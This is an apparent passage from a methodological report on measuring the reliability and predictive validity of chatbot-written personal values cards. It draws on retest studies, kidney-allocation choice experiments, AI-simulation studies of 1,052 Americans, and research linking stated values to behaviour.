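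The closest parallel to an open-ended values interview is a German study in which 105 people aged about 8 to 20 told their life stories twice in two weeks. They had 15 to 20 minutes each time, with a different interviewer who asked no questions. In *Agency and Communion in Brief Entire Life Narratives Across the Life Span*, Kemper, Martin and colleagues (2024) scored the stories for agency (such as achievement and taking control of one's life), communion (love, friendship and belonging), and how often these needs went unfulfilled.

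| Theme | Correlation after two weeks |
|---|---|
| Communion | 0.66 |
| Unfulfilled agency | 0.52 |
| Agency | 0.46 |
| Unfulfilled communion | 0.37 |

The coders agreed well with one another, so careless coding explains little of the inconsistency. Over four-year intervals, with older participants also included, the correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.47.

Before telling their stories, the participants also wrote down their seven most important memories. Two weeks later, they named an average of 46% to 67% of them again, depending on their age. Köber and Habermas treat this as a measure of reliability rather than of change, because few people's lives or self-images change that quickly. The older participants were more consistent, so adults in a values project might be more consistent than the average participant in this study.

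Without a short retest, researchers may mistake ordinary variation in answers for a change in the person. In *Response shift masks the treatment impact on patient reported outcomes (PROs)*, patients who had lost their teeth named the five most important areas of their lives before treatment and again three months later. The researchers assumed that patients who named different areas had changed their idea of a good life. Some probably had, but others might have named different areas if asked again a week after the first interview.

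A project can also report high "reliability" without having repeated anything. *AI and My Values* reports median reliabilities of 0.78 for the language model's answers to its values questionnaire and 0.72 for the participants' own. These figures measure internal consistency, or how well answers to questions about the same value fit together on one occasion. A person in an unusual mood could answer the questions consistently and still give quite different answers a week later.

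### Choosing who gets a kidney, again and again

We can also ask how stable the choices are, since a card can't be expected to predict choices that people don't repeat. The best evidence is about a difficult moral decision. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) extended the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues to a much larger group. Each imaginary patient now came with eight facts, including years of life to be gained, child dependents, past violent crimes and drinking before diagnosis.

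Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to five sessions spread over at most two weeks. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and the results cover only those 404. They may be more careful than the people who dropped out, so the general public might well be less consistent.

Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the facts and of the two patients so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeated pairs. For each pair, they counted how often a person chose the patient they had picked less often overall. On average, this happened about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. People were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient.

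These percentages make participants look more consistent than they were. Someone who picks Patient A eight times out of ten departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, but 16 of the 45 possible comparisons between their answers (36%) show a disagreement. Even someone who chose all ten answers by tossing a coin would depart from their "usual" answer only about 38% of the time on average, because the usual answer is whichever one came up more often. On the hardest pairs, participants were therefore about halfway between perfect consistency and tossing a coin.

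Accidental responses explain little of this inconsistency. In the larger of the 2024 studies, which analysed 52 people over up to ten sessions, participants had to confirm every choice. They went back to change fewer than 2% of their answers to the repeated pairs. Yet they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time on the three controversial pairs, compared with 1% or less on the three easy ones.

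Participants also took longer when they gave an answer that differed from their usual one, and they changed their answers most often when the two patients were nearly equal by their own weights. The inconsistency seems to come more from difficulty than from carelessness. Boerstler and colleagues add that someone who is indifferent between two patients could choose a different one each day without changing their policy.

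Keswani and colleagues then tested whether people's policies changed. They fitted a model to each session's 60 answers and measured how closely the predictions of models from different sessions matched on 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for chance. The further apart two sessions were, the less closely the predictions matched. The correlation was small (−0.12), but fitting errors can't easily explain it, because they should affect neighbouring sessions as much as distant ones.

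The participants fell into four groups, depending on whether they were above or below the median on each kind of stability.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few facts, and on fewer over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more facts, then simplified |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many facts |
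| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many facts and kept changing their weights |

The group sizes don't show how common instability is, because splitting at the median always labels about half the people unstable. The differences between the groups are more informative. People in the last group answered faster than those in the third, so they may have thought less about each pair.

The last group was also the hardest to predict. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the first. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points. When Keswani and colleagues trained individual models on one session and tested them on later ones, the errors for the last group grew with time in three of the four cases.

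Participants who completed all five sessions also rated how much each fact had influenced them, ranked the facts, and could describe their strategy. In an appendix, Keswani and colleagues compare these reports with each fact's importance as computed from the person's choices. The ratings differed most from the computed importance in the two groups that gave stable answers. People in these groups seem to have relied on a few facts but reported that several others also mattered, much like the doctors who overrated family history.

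The groups differed in these ratings with only borderline significance (p = 0.05), and did not clearly differ in their rankings or written descriptions. Still, the results give no reason to think that people who choose consistently are better at describing how they choose. An interviewer could therefore get a poor account from someone whose choices are very stable.

### How unreliability limits prediction

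If a card would have come out differently on another day, it can't predict choices very well. A formula from the theory of psychological testing gives the limit:

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of the card's score × reliability of the choices)

Reliability here is the correlation between two measurements of the same people. A card is text, so a researcher must first convert it to a number. Suppose a coder scores parents' cards from 0 to 10 for how much they emphasise a child's independence, and the researcher counts how often each parent lets the child decide. If the card scores correlate 0.7 across two interviews and the counts correlate 0.8 across two months, the limit on the correlation between scores and counts is √(0.7 × 0.8), about 0.75.

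Even if caring about independence completely determined what these parents did, we would expect a correlation of at most about 0.75. A researcher who found 0.45 should compare it with 0.75 instead of 1, which makes the result 60% of the possible maximum. If the card scores were only as reliable as the agency scores in the life stories (0.46), the limit would fall to about 0.61.

By a standard formula, interviewing everyone twice and averaging the scores would raise a reliability of 0.46 to 0.63, and the limit to about 0.71. This might be cheaper than perfecting a single interview.

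The limit holds only if the errors in the two measurements are random and unrelated. If a parent does the interview and makes the choices in the same bad mood, the mood can raise the correlation. Percentages of agreement can't be used in the formula, so the 80% agreement between kidney models isn't a reliability of 0.8. For percentages, researchers can measure how often people repeat their own answers, as one team did by retesting 1,052 Americans after two weeks.

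### Stable cards that are wrong

A card can be useless even if its retest score is high. Someone who answers every question about abortion with the same slogan will get much the same card each time if the chatbot doesn't probe beyond the slogan. A chatbot could also produce stable cards by writing nearly the same one for everybody who picks a given question. Comparing cards from different people who picked the same question would reveal the second problem but not the first, because different people have different slogans.

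People may also repeat a story because they have practised it. In *Autobiographical Memory Retrieval and Hippocampal Activation as a Function of Repetition*, people described their memories more consistently after recalling them several times, perhaps because they had developed a script. Someone who has told the chatbot about the fishing trip may tell it more smoothly the second time, which would make the two cards more alike without making either more accurate. The manager who sincerely believes that they listen to their staff would get a card about listening every time, whether or not they do.

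### Telling learning from noise

A changed card isn't necessarily a failure either. The participant who received the "Religious Adherence" card had once been ready to have an abortion and had since changed their mind. Interviews before and after that change should have led to different cards. Köber and Habermas similarly argue that a life story whose events never changed over many years would be too rigid. McAdams's students showed that they understood their own development better in their later accounts, and a good interview should pick up that kind of change.

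The kidney studies show that it is hard to tell from choices alone whether someone has learned. The people who came to rely on fewer facts may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should probably follow the later choices if people were learning and the earlier ones if they were tiring. They conclude that researchers need people's reasons, which an interview can supply, as well as their choices.

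A third interview would help to separate the two. Suppose a hundred people do interviews in January, May and September. If the differences between their cards are only noise, the September cards should resemble the January and May cards equally. If people have learned something lasting, the September cards should be closer to the May cards. The test works only for a group, because any one person's cards could match by luck. People may also remember the May interview better than the January one, which would produce the same pattern as lasting learning.

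The researcher can also ask about criteria that were on the first card but are missing from the second. In *Explaining change in content of life narratives over time* (2020), 145 people retold their life stories after four years, and researchers then asked them about memories they had left out. People could still recall many of these when prompted, so leaving out a memory didn't mean they had forgotten it. Similarly, someone whose second card doesn't mention curiosity may still care about it. The questions should include some criteria from strangers' cards, since people who also accept those are probably being agreeable.

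A researcher could show participants both of their cards and ask why they differ. Their explanations would be useful but need a control, because the choice-blindness experiments suggest that many people would explain a change that never happened. Some participants should therefore see two different drafts from the same transcript, presented in the same way as the others' cards. If they describe their personal growth just as convincingly, such explanations are poor evidence of learning. The researcher would have to tell them afterwards where the cards came from.

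The strongest evidence would come from choices made around the time of each interview. If a parent has moved from valuing obedience to valuing curiosity, the old card should fit the earlier choices better and the new card should fit the later ones better. If the new card fits both periods better, the parent probably hasn't changed much, and the second interview was more successful. If neither card fits either period, the difference between them hardly matters.

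## How to score predictions of later choices

If a card captures what guides someone's choices, a stranger who has read it should predict those choices better than a stranger who hasn't. This is the most direct of the three tests because the score depends on what the person chooses, not on what they think of the card. It is hard to judge whether a score is good, though, because on many questions a stranger can do well just by assuming that the person is like everybody else.

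### Setting up the test

Suppose researchers interview 200 parents in January, write a card for each and save the final versions. In March, they ask every parent to choose what to do in the same 30 situations. Predictors, who can be people or a language model, then read one card at a time, without a name or any other information, and guess what that parent chose.

The researchers freeze the cards in January because a card edited after March could simply describe what the parent did. If a parent asks for a correction in February, the researchers can keep both versions and score each. They should also set the scoring rule before they see any choices, or they may be tempted to pick the rule that gives the cards the best score.

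Predictors must know only what the card says about the parent. The interviewer can't be a predictor, because they may remember that the parent is a police officer. A chatbot can't make predictions in the conversation that produced the card, because it would still have the transcript. If a model makes the predictions, the researchers need to start a new conversation for each card and use the same model version throughout.

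The two months between interview and choices keep a passing mood from affecting both. Existing data sometimes contain such a gap. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses the answers that members of a Dutch survey panel gave before 2023 to predict what the same people answered from 2023 on. In a values project, the interview itself may also change what people do later, so the project needs a separate control group.

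### Which choices to predict

The choices have to match the claim that the card makes.

| Choices | Claim they test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the person's own life, reported in a diary | How the person will behave | People face different situations and report them selectively |
| Choices with real money at stake | How the person behaves when it costs something | The stakes are small and the tasks unfamiliar |
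| Imaginary situations | What the person thinks they would do | People may describe their ideals |
| Preferences between chatbot replies | What the person wants from a chatbot | They may live by something else |

Preferences between chatbot replies would be the fairest test of the cards in MGE's trial, which describe what ChatGPT should do. But researchers who want to draw conclusions about people's own lives need choices from those lives. Imaginary situations are a practical compromise because everyone can respond to the same ones. The researchers could also ask some of the parents to keep a diary, and check whether those who say they would put the homework aside ever do.

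New situations are a harder test than familiar ones. A parent who told the chatbot about homework may get a card that amounts to a rule about homework, and that card will predict homework decisions well even if it captures nothing deeper about the parent. If it also predicts what the parent does when a child lies or wants to quit the football team, it has captured something more general, and the more the situations differ, the more general it is. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tests its method on people and products new to the method, but every question is about buying a product at a given price, so success there is evidence only about that kind of choice.

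The situations must also be ones where people with different cards would act differently. Nearly every parent would stop a child from touching a hot stove, so a predictor could usually be right without seeing a card. Suppose instead that a child wants to finish building something on the computer, but the parent has promised to read to a younger sibling at eight. A card about moments of curiosity suggests letting the child finish, while a card about keeping promises suggests stopping the child.

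In a pilot study, readers can predict choices from the cards of a few other parents, and the researchers can keep the situations in which different cards lead to different predictions. They have to select the situations before the 200 parents choose, because dropping some afterwards would let them keep only the ones where the cards happened to work. The result will show how well cards predict choices in the selected situations, which may be a small part of a parent's week.

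Even when a situation divides the group, individual parents may be as inconsistent about it as people were about the hardest pairs of kidney patients. Asking the same questions again two weeks later shows whether their answers are consistent enough for a card to predict.

### What to compare the score with

If the predictors get 68% of the parents' choices right, the researchers can't interpret that score until they know how well the predictors could have done without the card.

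| Comparison | What it tells the researchers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | Whether the card adds anything to knowing what people usually do |
| The person's age, sex, race, politics and so on | Whether the card adds anything to knowing what group they belong to |
| Another person's card | Whether it matters whose card the predictor reads |
| The full interview transcript | How much the card leaves out |
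| The person's past choices | Whether an interview beats simply watching what someone does |

The most common answer should be taken from people outside the test where possible, since a real predictor wouldn't know how the 200 parents answered. Demographics matter because a card can reveal them indirectly. Someone who reads "Religious Adherence" on a card can guess a good deal about the owner's politics, and could then predict their views on many subjects without learning anything about their values. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested digital twins, which are simulations of particular people built from data about them. Twins with rich individual data were 74.8% accurate and twins with demographics alone were 74.6% accurate, a difference that could easily be chance. The richer twins did correlate better with people's answers, so the extra data had some use. But without the demographics-only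 comparison, readers couldn't have told from the 74.8% figure how little the extra data added to accuracy.

The most important comparison for a values project is with predictions made from another person's card. Any sensible card could improve predictions just by reminding the predictor to think about what a caring parent would do. The stranger's card should come from the same interview question, for the same reason as in a recognition test. If predictors score 68% with the parent's own card and 67% with a stranger's, the card contains almost nothing specific to its owner. *S²-MAS* (2026), a system for simulating consumers, measures what information about a respondent adds by using a similar pair of controls, the majority answer to each question and a matched profile.

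A card can be useful without beating the transcript or past choices. A card that predicts nearly as well as a two-hour transcript is a good summary. If a person's past choices predict better than the card, the researchers can give predictors both and see whether adding the card improves their predictions. Even if it doesn't, the person can read the card and object to it, which is harder to do with a list of past choices.

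### Predicting the answers of 1,052 Americans

No published study has tested values cards this way, but a study of much longer interviews comes close. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they revised in November 2026 with a newer model. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours about their life story, family, work, health, money and politics. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test and played games for money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

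The language model Claude Opus 5.5 read a person's transcript and predicted that person's answers to 150 GSS questions. It also predicted these answers from other information, including a short paragraph in which the person described themselves. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the accuracies.

| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Accuracy ÷ retest | Share of the gap closed |
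|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Dividing by the retest accuracy makes the interviews look excellent. At 69.4 ÷ 79.5, the model was 87% as good at reproducing people's answers as the people themselves. But giving everyone the most common answer, which requires no interview at all, already reaches 75% on this measure. A better measure starts from what the predictor could have achieved without information about the person:

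share of the gap closed = (score − baseline) ÷ (retest − baseline)

For the interviews, this is (69.4 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3), or 50%. Two hours of conversation took the model halfway from the accuracy of guessing the typical answer to the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers. That is a substantial gain, and 50% describes it much more informatively than 87%. A values project could use the same formula, with the model's score when given a stranger's card as the baseline.

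The study is best known for reporting, in its 2024 version, that simulations using the older model GPT-4o were 85% as accurate as people's own retest. Papers such as *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) still repeat this figure. Park and colleagues have since excluded 27 GSS questions that were nearly the same as interview questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) quotes a later revision in which simulations based on interviews reached 83% and those based on demographics alone reached 74%. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites another set of twins that reached about 87.7% of retest accuracy. Readers need a baseline for each of these figures to tell how much of the accuracy came from information about the individual.

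Most of the answers in the table come from the same wave of the study as the interviews. Scoring the predictions against the answers from two weeks later is a better test of how well they predict later choices. Accuracy fell from 69.4% to 68.5% for predictions based on interviews and from 69.3% to 67.7% for those based on survey answers. The larger drop for survey answers may mean that a passing mood or misreading affected both those answers and the ones they were used to predict. Both drops are small, but two weeks is a short time.

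### Why the retest isn't a ceiling

A good predictor could match a person's answers more often than the person does on a retest, because a retest compares two answers that can both contain mistakes, while a prediction is compared with only one.

Suppose a question has two options and everyone has a settled answer, but on each occasion they have some chance of picking the other option by accident. If these slips are independent, a person's two answers agree when they slip both times or neither time:

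agreement = (1 − slip rate)² + (slip rate)²

An agreement of 80% then implies a slip rate of about 11%. Someone who knew every person's settled answer would be wrong only when the person slipped, so they would score about 89%. In general, the best possible score is

½ + ½ × √(2 × agreement − 1)

In Park's study, people repeated their answers to the 52 two-option questions 88.4% of the time. If every response had the same chance of differing from the person's settled answer, a predictor who knew the settled answers would score about 94%. The best simulation without special training, which used both the interview and the other survey answers, scored 83.8%.

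Some predictions beat the retest. In the GPT-4o version, the interview simulations correctly predicted whether people had a supervisor at work 83% of the time, while people's own two answers agreed only about 79% of the time. Several minutes of someone describing their job may well be more reliable than a single hurried survey answer.

The calculation is simplified, because people can also remember their first answer and repeat it, including any slip. This would make them look more consistent than they are, so the best possible score would be lower than calculated. Park and colleagues found some sign of this. The average correlation between people's answers two weeks apart was 0.81, compared with a reliability of 0.73 that other researchers had estimated for the same questions from waves of the GSS two years apart. Other people have no settled answer to predict. The retest is still a useful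 benchmark, but closing 50% of the gap to it doesn't mean capturing half of what could be predicted. If the best possible score were 89%, the interviews would have closed only 34% of the gap.

### What a short card would keep

A values card is a few lines long and leaves out most of what people told the interviewer, so its score would depend on which parts of an interview make the predictions accurate. Some parts contain answers to the test questions. Claude Opus 5.5 read the transcripts of 200 participants and judged that they stated the answer to 10.5% of the GSS questions outright, and stated or implied it for 41.4%. For example, one person had been on disability benefits for about 17 years, so they presumably had no supervisor. Such overlap can inflate a score. Including the 27 excluded questions would have raised the interviews' accuracy to 72.4%. Researchers testing a card should likewise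 remove any situation that resembles the story the person told the chatbot.

The interviews helped most with self-descriptions and facts, and much less with the attitudes that a values card is about.

| Type of GSS question | Demographics | Interview | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviour | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| Self-descriptions, such as health and happiness | 45% | 66% | 76% |
| Political attitudes and votes | 62% | 67% | 78% |
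| Social and moral attitudes | 61% | 65% | 79% |

Two-hour interviews predicted social and moral attitudes only 4 points better than demographics did, compared with 21 points better for self-descriptions and 15 for facts. A card would deliberately leave out most of what helped with self-descriptions and facts, because a person's job, health and happiness aren't values. An interview entirely about values might add more than 4 points on moral questions, since the script used here covered household bills and work schedules in detail but gave the question "What do you value the most in your life?" only 80 seconds.

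Prediction accuracy fell surprisingly little, from 69.4% to 68.7%, when GPT-4o turned each transcript into bullet points. Removing a random 80% of each interview lowered it to 67.1%. These results are encouraging for short statements because they suggest that accurate prediction doesn't require the person's exact words or most of the conversation. But the summaries kept facts such as where someone grew up and whether they had children, which a values card would leave out.

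Predictions from the self-written paragraphs, however, were 59.7% accurate, about the same as giving everyone the most common answer. This is a reason for caution about cards, because the paragraphs are probably closer to a card in length and often mentioned what people cared about. One participant wrote that they loved being outdoors and valued their family a lot, which, like the statements in Forer's sketch, would fit a great many people. A good interviewer should get beyond such statements, and the test would show whether the card does.

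It also matters whether the summary's writer knows which choices it will be used to predict. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, a short description of each person predicted their purchases about as well as the full transcript of their survey answers did, but the software was given the purchase questions (though not the answers) before it selected what to look for. A chatbot writing a parent's values card in January lacks that information, because it doesn't know what choices the parent will face in March.

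### Personality and money

The personality test measured five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. For each person, Park and colleagues correlated the five predicted scores with the five actual ones. The average correlation was 0.83 for predictions from interviews and 0.73 for predictions from demographics, compared with 0.95 for the retest. The 0.73 is high partly because many people have similar profiles, so a predictor can do well by knowing which traits people usually score highly on. The size of the errors is more informative. On a scale from 1 to 5, the interview predictions were off by 0.57 on average, compared with 0.65 for predicting the average score for everyone and 0.30 for the retest. So the interviews closed only about a quarter of the gap between predicting the average and the retest. A values project that scores cards by correlation should therefore check whether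 the cards predict which people score higher than others on the same question.

The interviews didn't improve predictions of choices that involved money. Participants played five games, and their choices in one of them decided their bonus. In one game, they divided $5 between themselves and a stranger. In another, they chose how much of $4 to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and split equally among four players. The table shows the average error, with every choice converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

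| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| Interview | 0.28 |
| The average choice for everyone | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 0.27 |
| The person's own choices two weeks later | 0.21 |

Part of the problem was that the model underestimated how much people give in general. It predicted that they would put 54% of their money into the common pot, but they put in 74%. An error like this can hide accurate predictions about how individuals differ, so the researchers also checked whether the model predicted who would give more than others within each game. The correlation was 0.11 with interviews, 0.04 with demographics and 0.44 for the retest. The interviews contained a little information about who was generous, but far less than people's own earlier choices.

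The games also show that a predictor can have a low error without distinguishing between people. A model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' demographics and choices had an error of only 0.25, although it predicted the same choice for everyone in each of the five games. It did better than predicting the average choice because the median is the single guess that minimises this kind of error. Researchers should use the best single guess as their baseline. Otherwise, a card may seem to help when the predictor has only found a better answer to give everyone.

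This is the most worrying result for values cards, because the games were the only part of the individual predictions in which people's choices could cost them money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values translate into behaviour when incentives change. But no one said in their interview how they would play the games, and the model found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. An interview about times when someone shared money or refused to might predict their play better. The stakes were also small, and a person can care deeply about their family's welfare and still keep $5 from a stranger. Researchers can't assume that a card that predicts opinions will also predict paid choices, so they have to test both.

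### Confident predictions about inconsistent people

Claude Opus 5.5 was much more consistent than the people it simulated. Given the same 200 interviews twice, it made the same GSS prediction 96% of the time, while those participants repeated their own answers 80% of the time. The model also repeated most of its mistakes, so its consistency doesn't show that it was accurate. GPT-4o was less consistent, repeating its predictions 79% of the time in a smaller comparison. A values project gains little from asking a very consistent model the same question ten times. Having several people or different models read each card would better test whether the predictions depend on one reader's interpretation.

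A single firm prediction also misdescribes someone who wavers. Suppose a parent lets the child finish at the computer seven times out of ten. A predictor who says "certain to let the child finish" and one who says "70% likely" name the same option and are right equally often, but the second describes the parent better. The Brier score measures this difference. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the parent lets the child finish and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. The certain predictor gets 0.30, the one who said 70% gets 0.21, and someone who always said 50% would get 0.25.

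To see what a card adds, researchers can compare its Brier score with that of a baseline:

skill = 1 − (Brier score with the card ÷ Brier score of the baseline)

A skill of 0 means the card didn't help, and 1 means perfect prediction. Park and colleagues calculated skill for 200 participants, using the share of people who gave each answer as the baseline. It was 0.03 with demographics, 0.21 with interviews, and 0.28 with interviews and survey answers together. For a values card, the baseline could be the probabilities the same predictor gives after reading a stranger's card.

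## How well stated values have predicted choices

Several studies besides the one of 1,052 Americans have carried out part of a prediction test of values cards. The least similar to that test pooled the criteria of a whole crowd. Others compared individuals' questionnaire answers with their choices in imaginary situations. The most similar gave a language model a person's interview or a written description of their values. Stated values usually helped predict choices, but often only a little.

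### Criteria from a crowd

CoVal is a dataset of criteria for judging chatbot answers, which OpenAI released in January 2026. To build it, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each up to 20 questions a user might ask, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants first ranked four answers to each question. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. For the basic-income question, participants wanted the answer to cite evidence from real trials and not to hint that poorer people are lazy.

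The researchers used these ratings to score new answers, with higher scores for answers that met more of the crowd's favoured criteria. They tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the questions. Of the original participants, 685 returned, and 297 new people from 31 countries joined them. Everyone ranked three answers to each question: the crowd's original favourite, a language model's rewrite of it to meet more of the criteria, and another rewrite by the model to make it clearer and more helpful without using the criteria.

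When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the average of everyone's rankings better than they matched individuals' preferences, putting about 75% of the pairs in the same order as the average.

The two figures differ because people disagree. Suppose 65 out of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B. A score that favours A matches the majority but is wrong about 35 people. No shared score can do better than 65% on this pair, because it makes the same prediction for everybody.

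CoVal therefore validates a crowd's criteria, not any one person's. Someone who wants a chatbot to take sides on basic income gets the same prediction as someone who wants a balanced answer. The returning participants saw only questions for which they had already rated criteria, so the researchers could have scored the new answers by each person's own ratings. They could then have checked whether these scores predicted that person's rankings better than scores based on a stranger's ratings.

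CoVal also involved no interviews. Participants rated or typed their criteria, and nobody asked them about the reasons behind those criteria. They did this right after reading four answers to the same question, so some criteria may describe only what they had liked in one of those answers.

The choice of test answers probably also helped the scores match the crowd's order, since a model had rewritten one of the three answers to meet the criteria. On the four original answers, the scores matched the crowd's order for only about 60% of pairs, even though the same people had supplied the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two sets of answers are too different to compare directly, but the lower figure is a reason not to expect 75% agreement everywhere.

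### Questionnaire values and imaginary choices

Two studies from 2026 compared what people said they valued with what they chose in written situations. In one, *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues recruited 55 Americans and analysed the answers of the 47 who passed enough attention checks. Participants filled in a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and then chose what to do in about 110 situations based on Reddit posts.

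In one situation from the study's dataset, a separated parent learns that their ex plans to take their three-year-old to the home of the ex's new partner, where there will be a bouncy castle. The parent has four options, each representing a different value: insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify what the two had agreed, focus on how much the child will enjoy it, or remind the ex of the family's traditions.

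The correlation between questionnaire values and choices was 0.41, which Huang and colleagues describe as a gap between knowing and acting. However, this figure seems to come from comparing the group's average score for each of the ten values with how often the group chose that value. If so, it doesn't show whether people who care more about security choose the secure option more often.

A group's average stated values can match its average choices even when the questionnaire fails to predict what each person chooses. This would happen if half the group said they valued security most, the other half said achievement, and each half chose the options that represented the other half's value. The averages can also differ when the questionnaire works well. If all the options that represented power sounded unpleasant, the group would rarely choose them, even if the people who valued power most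 still chose them more often than anyone else.

Individual choices were hard to measure in this study. Five situations appeared twice in the same session, and participants gave the same answer only 69% of the time. The researchers calculated that even with 107 situations, an estimate of how often one person chooses a given value may be accurate only to within 15 percentage points.

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) compared individuals' stated values with their choices. Sixty-five Vietnamese participants answered ten questions from the World Values Survey, a large international survey, and chose between two options in 30 situations, three for each question. The table shows how each person's survey answer correlated with the number of matching choices they made.

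| Subject of the survey question | Correlation with choices |
|---|---|
| Importance of God | 0.65 |
| Respect for authority | 0.58 |
| Homosexuality | 0.57 |
| Independence or obedience in children | 0.41 |
| Happiness | 0.20 |
| Signing petitions | 0.13 |
| National pride | 0.12 |
| Abortion | 0.07 |
| Security or self-expression as a national goal | −0.11 |
| Trust in other people | −0.30 |

Six of the ten subjects met the researchers' standard of a statistically significant result on at least one of two tests. These were the first four in the table, abortion (which passed only the other test) and trust. But the correlation for trust was negative, so people who said they trusted others apparently made fewer trusting choices. The survey answers therefore predicted choices in the expected direction on at most five subjects.

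Dang and colleagues point out that some of the failures came from situations that didn't quite match the survey questions. For example, the survey asked people how happy they were, while the situations made them weigh happiness against duty. An unhappy person may well think that happiness matters more than duty. The survey also asked about goals for the country, while the situations were about decisions in a person's own life.

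The four strong correlations are encouraging for a card whose claims closely match the choices. But people answered the survey questions and made the choices in the same study, and may have wanted to look consistent. Someone who has just said God is very important in their life might hesitate to vote for replacing religious holidays at work.

### Decades of research on values and behaviour

Psychologists have also compared people's values with what they do, or say they do, in everyday life. Lee, Bardi and colleagues write in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* that most research has found weak to moderate relations between the two. Psychologists usually call a correlation of 0.1 weak and one of 0.3 moderate. At 0.3, differences in a value account for 9% of the variation in behaviour between people.

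Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, tend to cover one kind of behaviour at a time. *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors* includes one on prosocial and antisocial behaviour, and Hurst, Dittmar and colleagues (2013) pooled studies of materialistic values and environmental behaviour. Researchers have studied very different kinds of behaviour, as *New Approaches in Exploring Value-Behavior Relations* points out, so an average across all of them would be hard to interpret.

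People's values also correlate more strongly with the behaviour they report themselves than with the behaviour that others report or observe. *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* attributes this difference to values being part of people's identity and to people wanting to appear consistent. Since most studies rely on self-reports, a values card would probably predict observed behaviour less well than the published correlations suggest.

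Some values predict behaviour much better than others. In the three studies reported in *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) found strong relations with behaviour for tradition and for stimulation, the pursuit of novelty and excitement. The relations were moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

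Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social pressure may explain the difference. If nearly everyone visits a sick friend because people expect it, knowing who values kindness most won't help much in predicting who visits. Few people feel obliged to go skydiving, so those who go are mostly people who enjoy excitement. Social pressure could also make many values cards less useful for predicting choices. Honest Exchange, for example, describes considerate behaviour that friends and colleagues expect from everybody.

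In a large and varied sample, Lee and colleagues found that values were more strongly related to everyday behaviour among people who considered those values important. An interviewer who asks what someone cherishes will mostly hear about such values, so a card may predict behaviour better than the average correlation implies. However, this study also relied on self-reported behaviour.

A general value can also correlate more strongly with the behaviours expected from another value than with its own. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* compared 19 values with 19 sets of behaviours, one expected from each value. Nearly all the values correlated with their own set, but only 11 correlated with it more strongly than with any other. Caring for others, for example, was more closely related to the behaviours of a neighbouring value. A card could therefore predict someone's choices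 fairly well even if a related value would describe that person better.

The situation also affects how well values predict choices. *New Approaches in Exploring Value-Behavior Relations* lists several conditions that may strengthen or weaken the link between values and behavior, including whether something has brought the value to mind. A parent who values children's curiosity may be more likely to act on that value just after reading an article about it than on an ordinary evening with homework to finish.

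### One choice or many

A value can predict a pattern of choices well even when it predicts any single choice poorly. Suppose half of all parents especially value curiosity and let their child finish what they are doing at the computer on 60% of evenings, while the other parents do so on 40%. The decision on a given evening also depends on other things, such as how tired the parent is and whether there is school the next day. Someone who knew only the parents' values could predict a single evening's decision correctly at most 60% of the time.

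These other influences largely cancel out over many evenings. The table is based on the assumptions that one evening doesn't affect the next and that the parents in each group are otherwise alike.

| Evenings counted | Correlation between the value and how often the child finishes | Chance that a parent who values curiosity lets the child finish more often than one from the other group |
|---|---|---|
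| 1 | 0.20 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.54 | 76% |
| 50 | 0.82 | 97% |

The chance for one evening is low because the two parents do the same thing almost half the time. The three rows differ only in the number of evenings, and the value has the same influence on each evening. Two researchers could therefore study the same parents for different numbers of evenings and report correlations of 0.20 and 0.82.

Many studies of values ask how often people do something or combine several behaviours, which averages out some of the chance influences on each act. A correlation of 0.3 from such a study probably implies a weaker link with any single act. Averaging over more choices doesn't remove influences that stay the same. If a parent always gets home late from work, the child may have to stop an activity early every evening, whatever the parent values.

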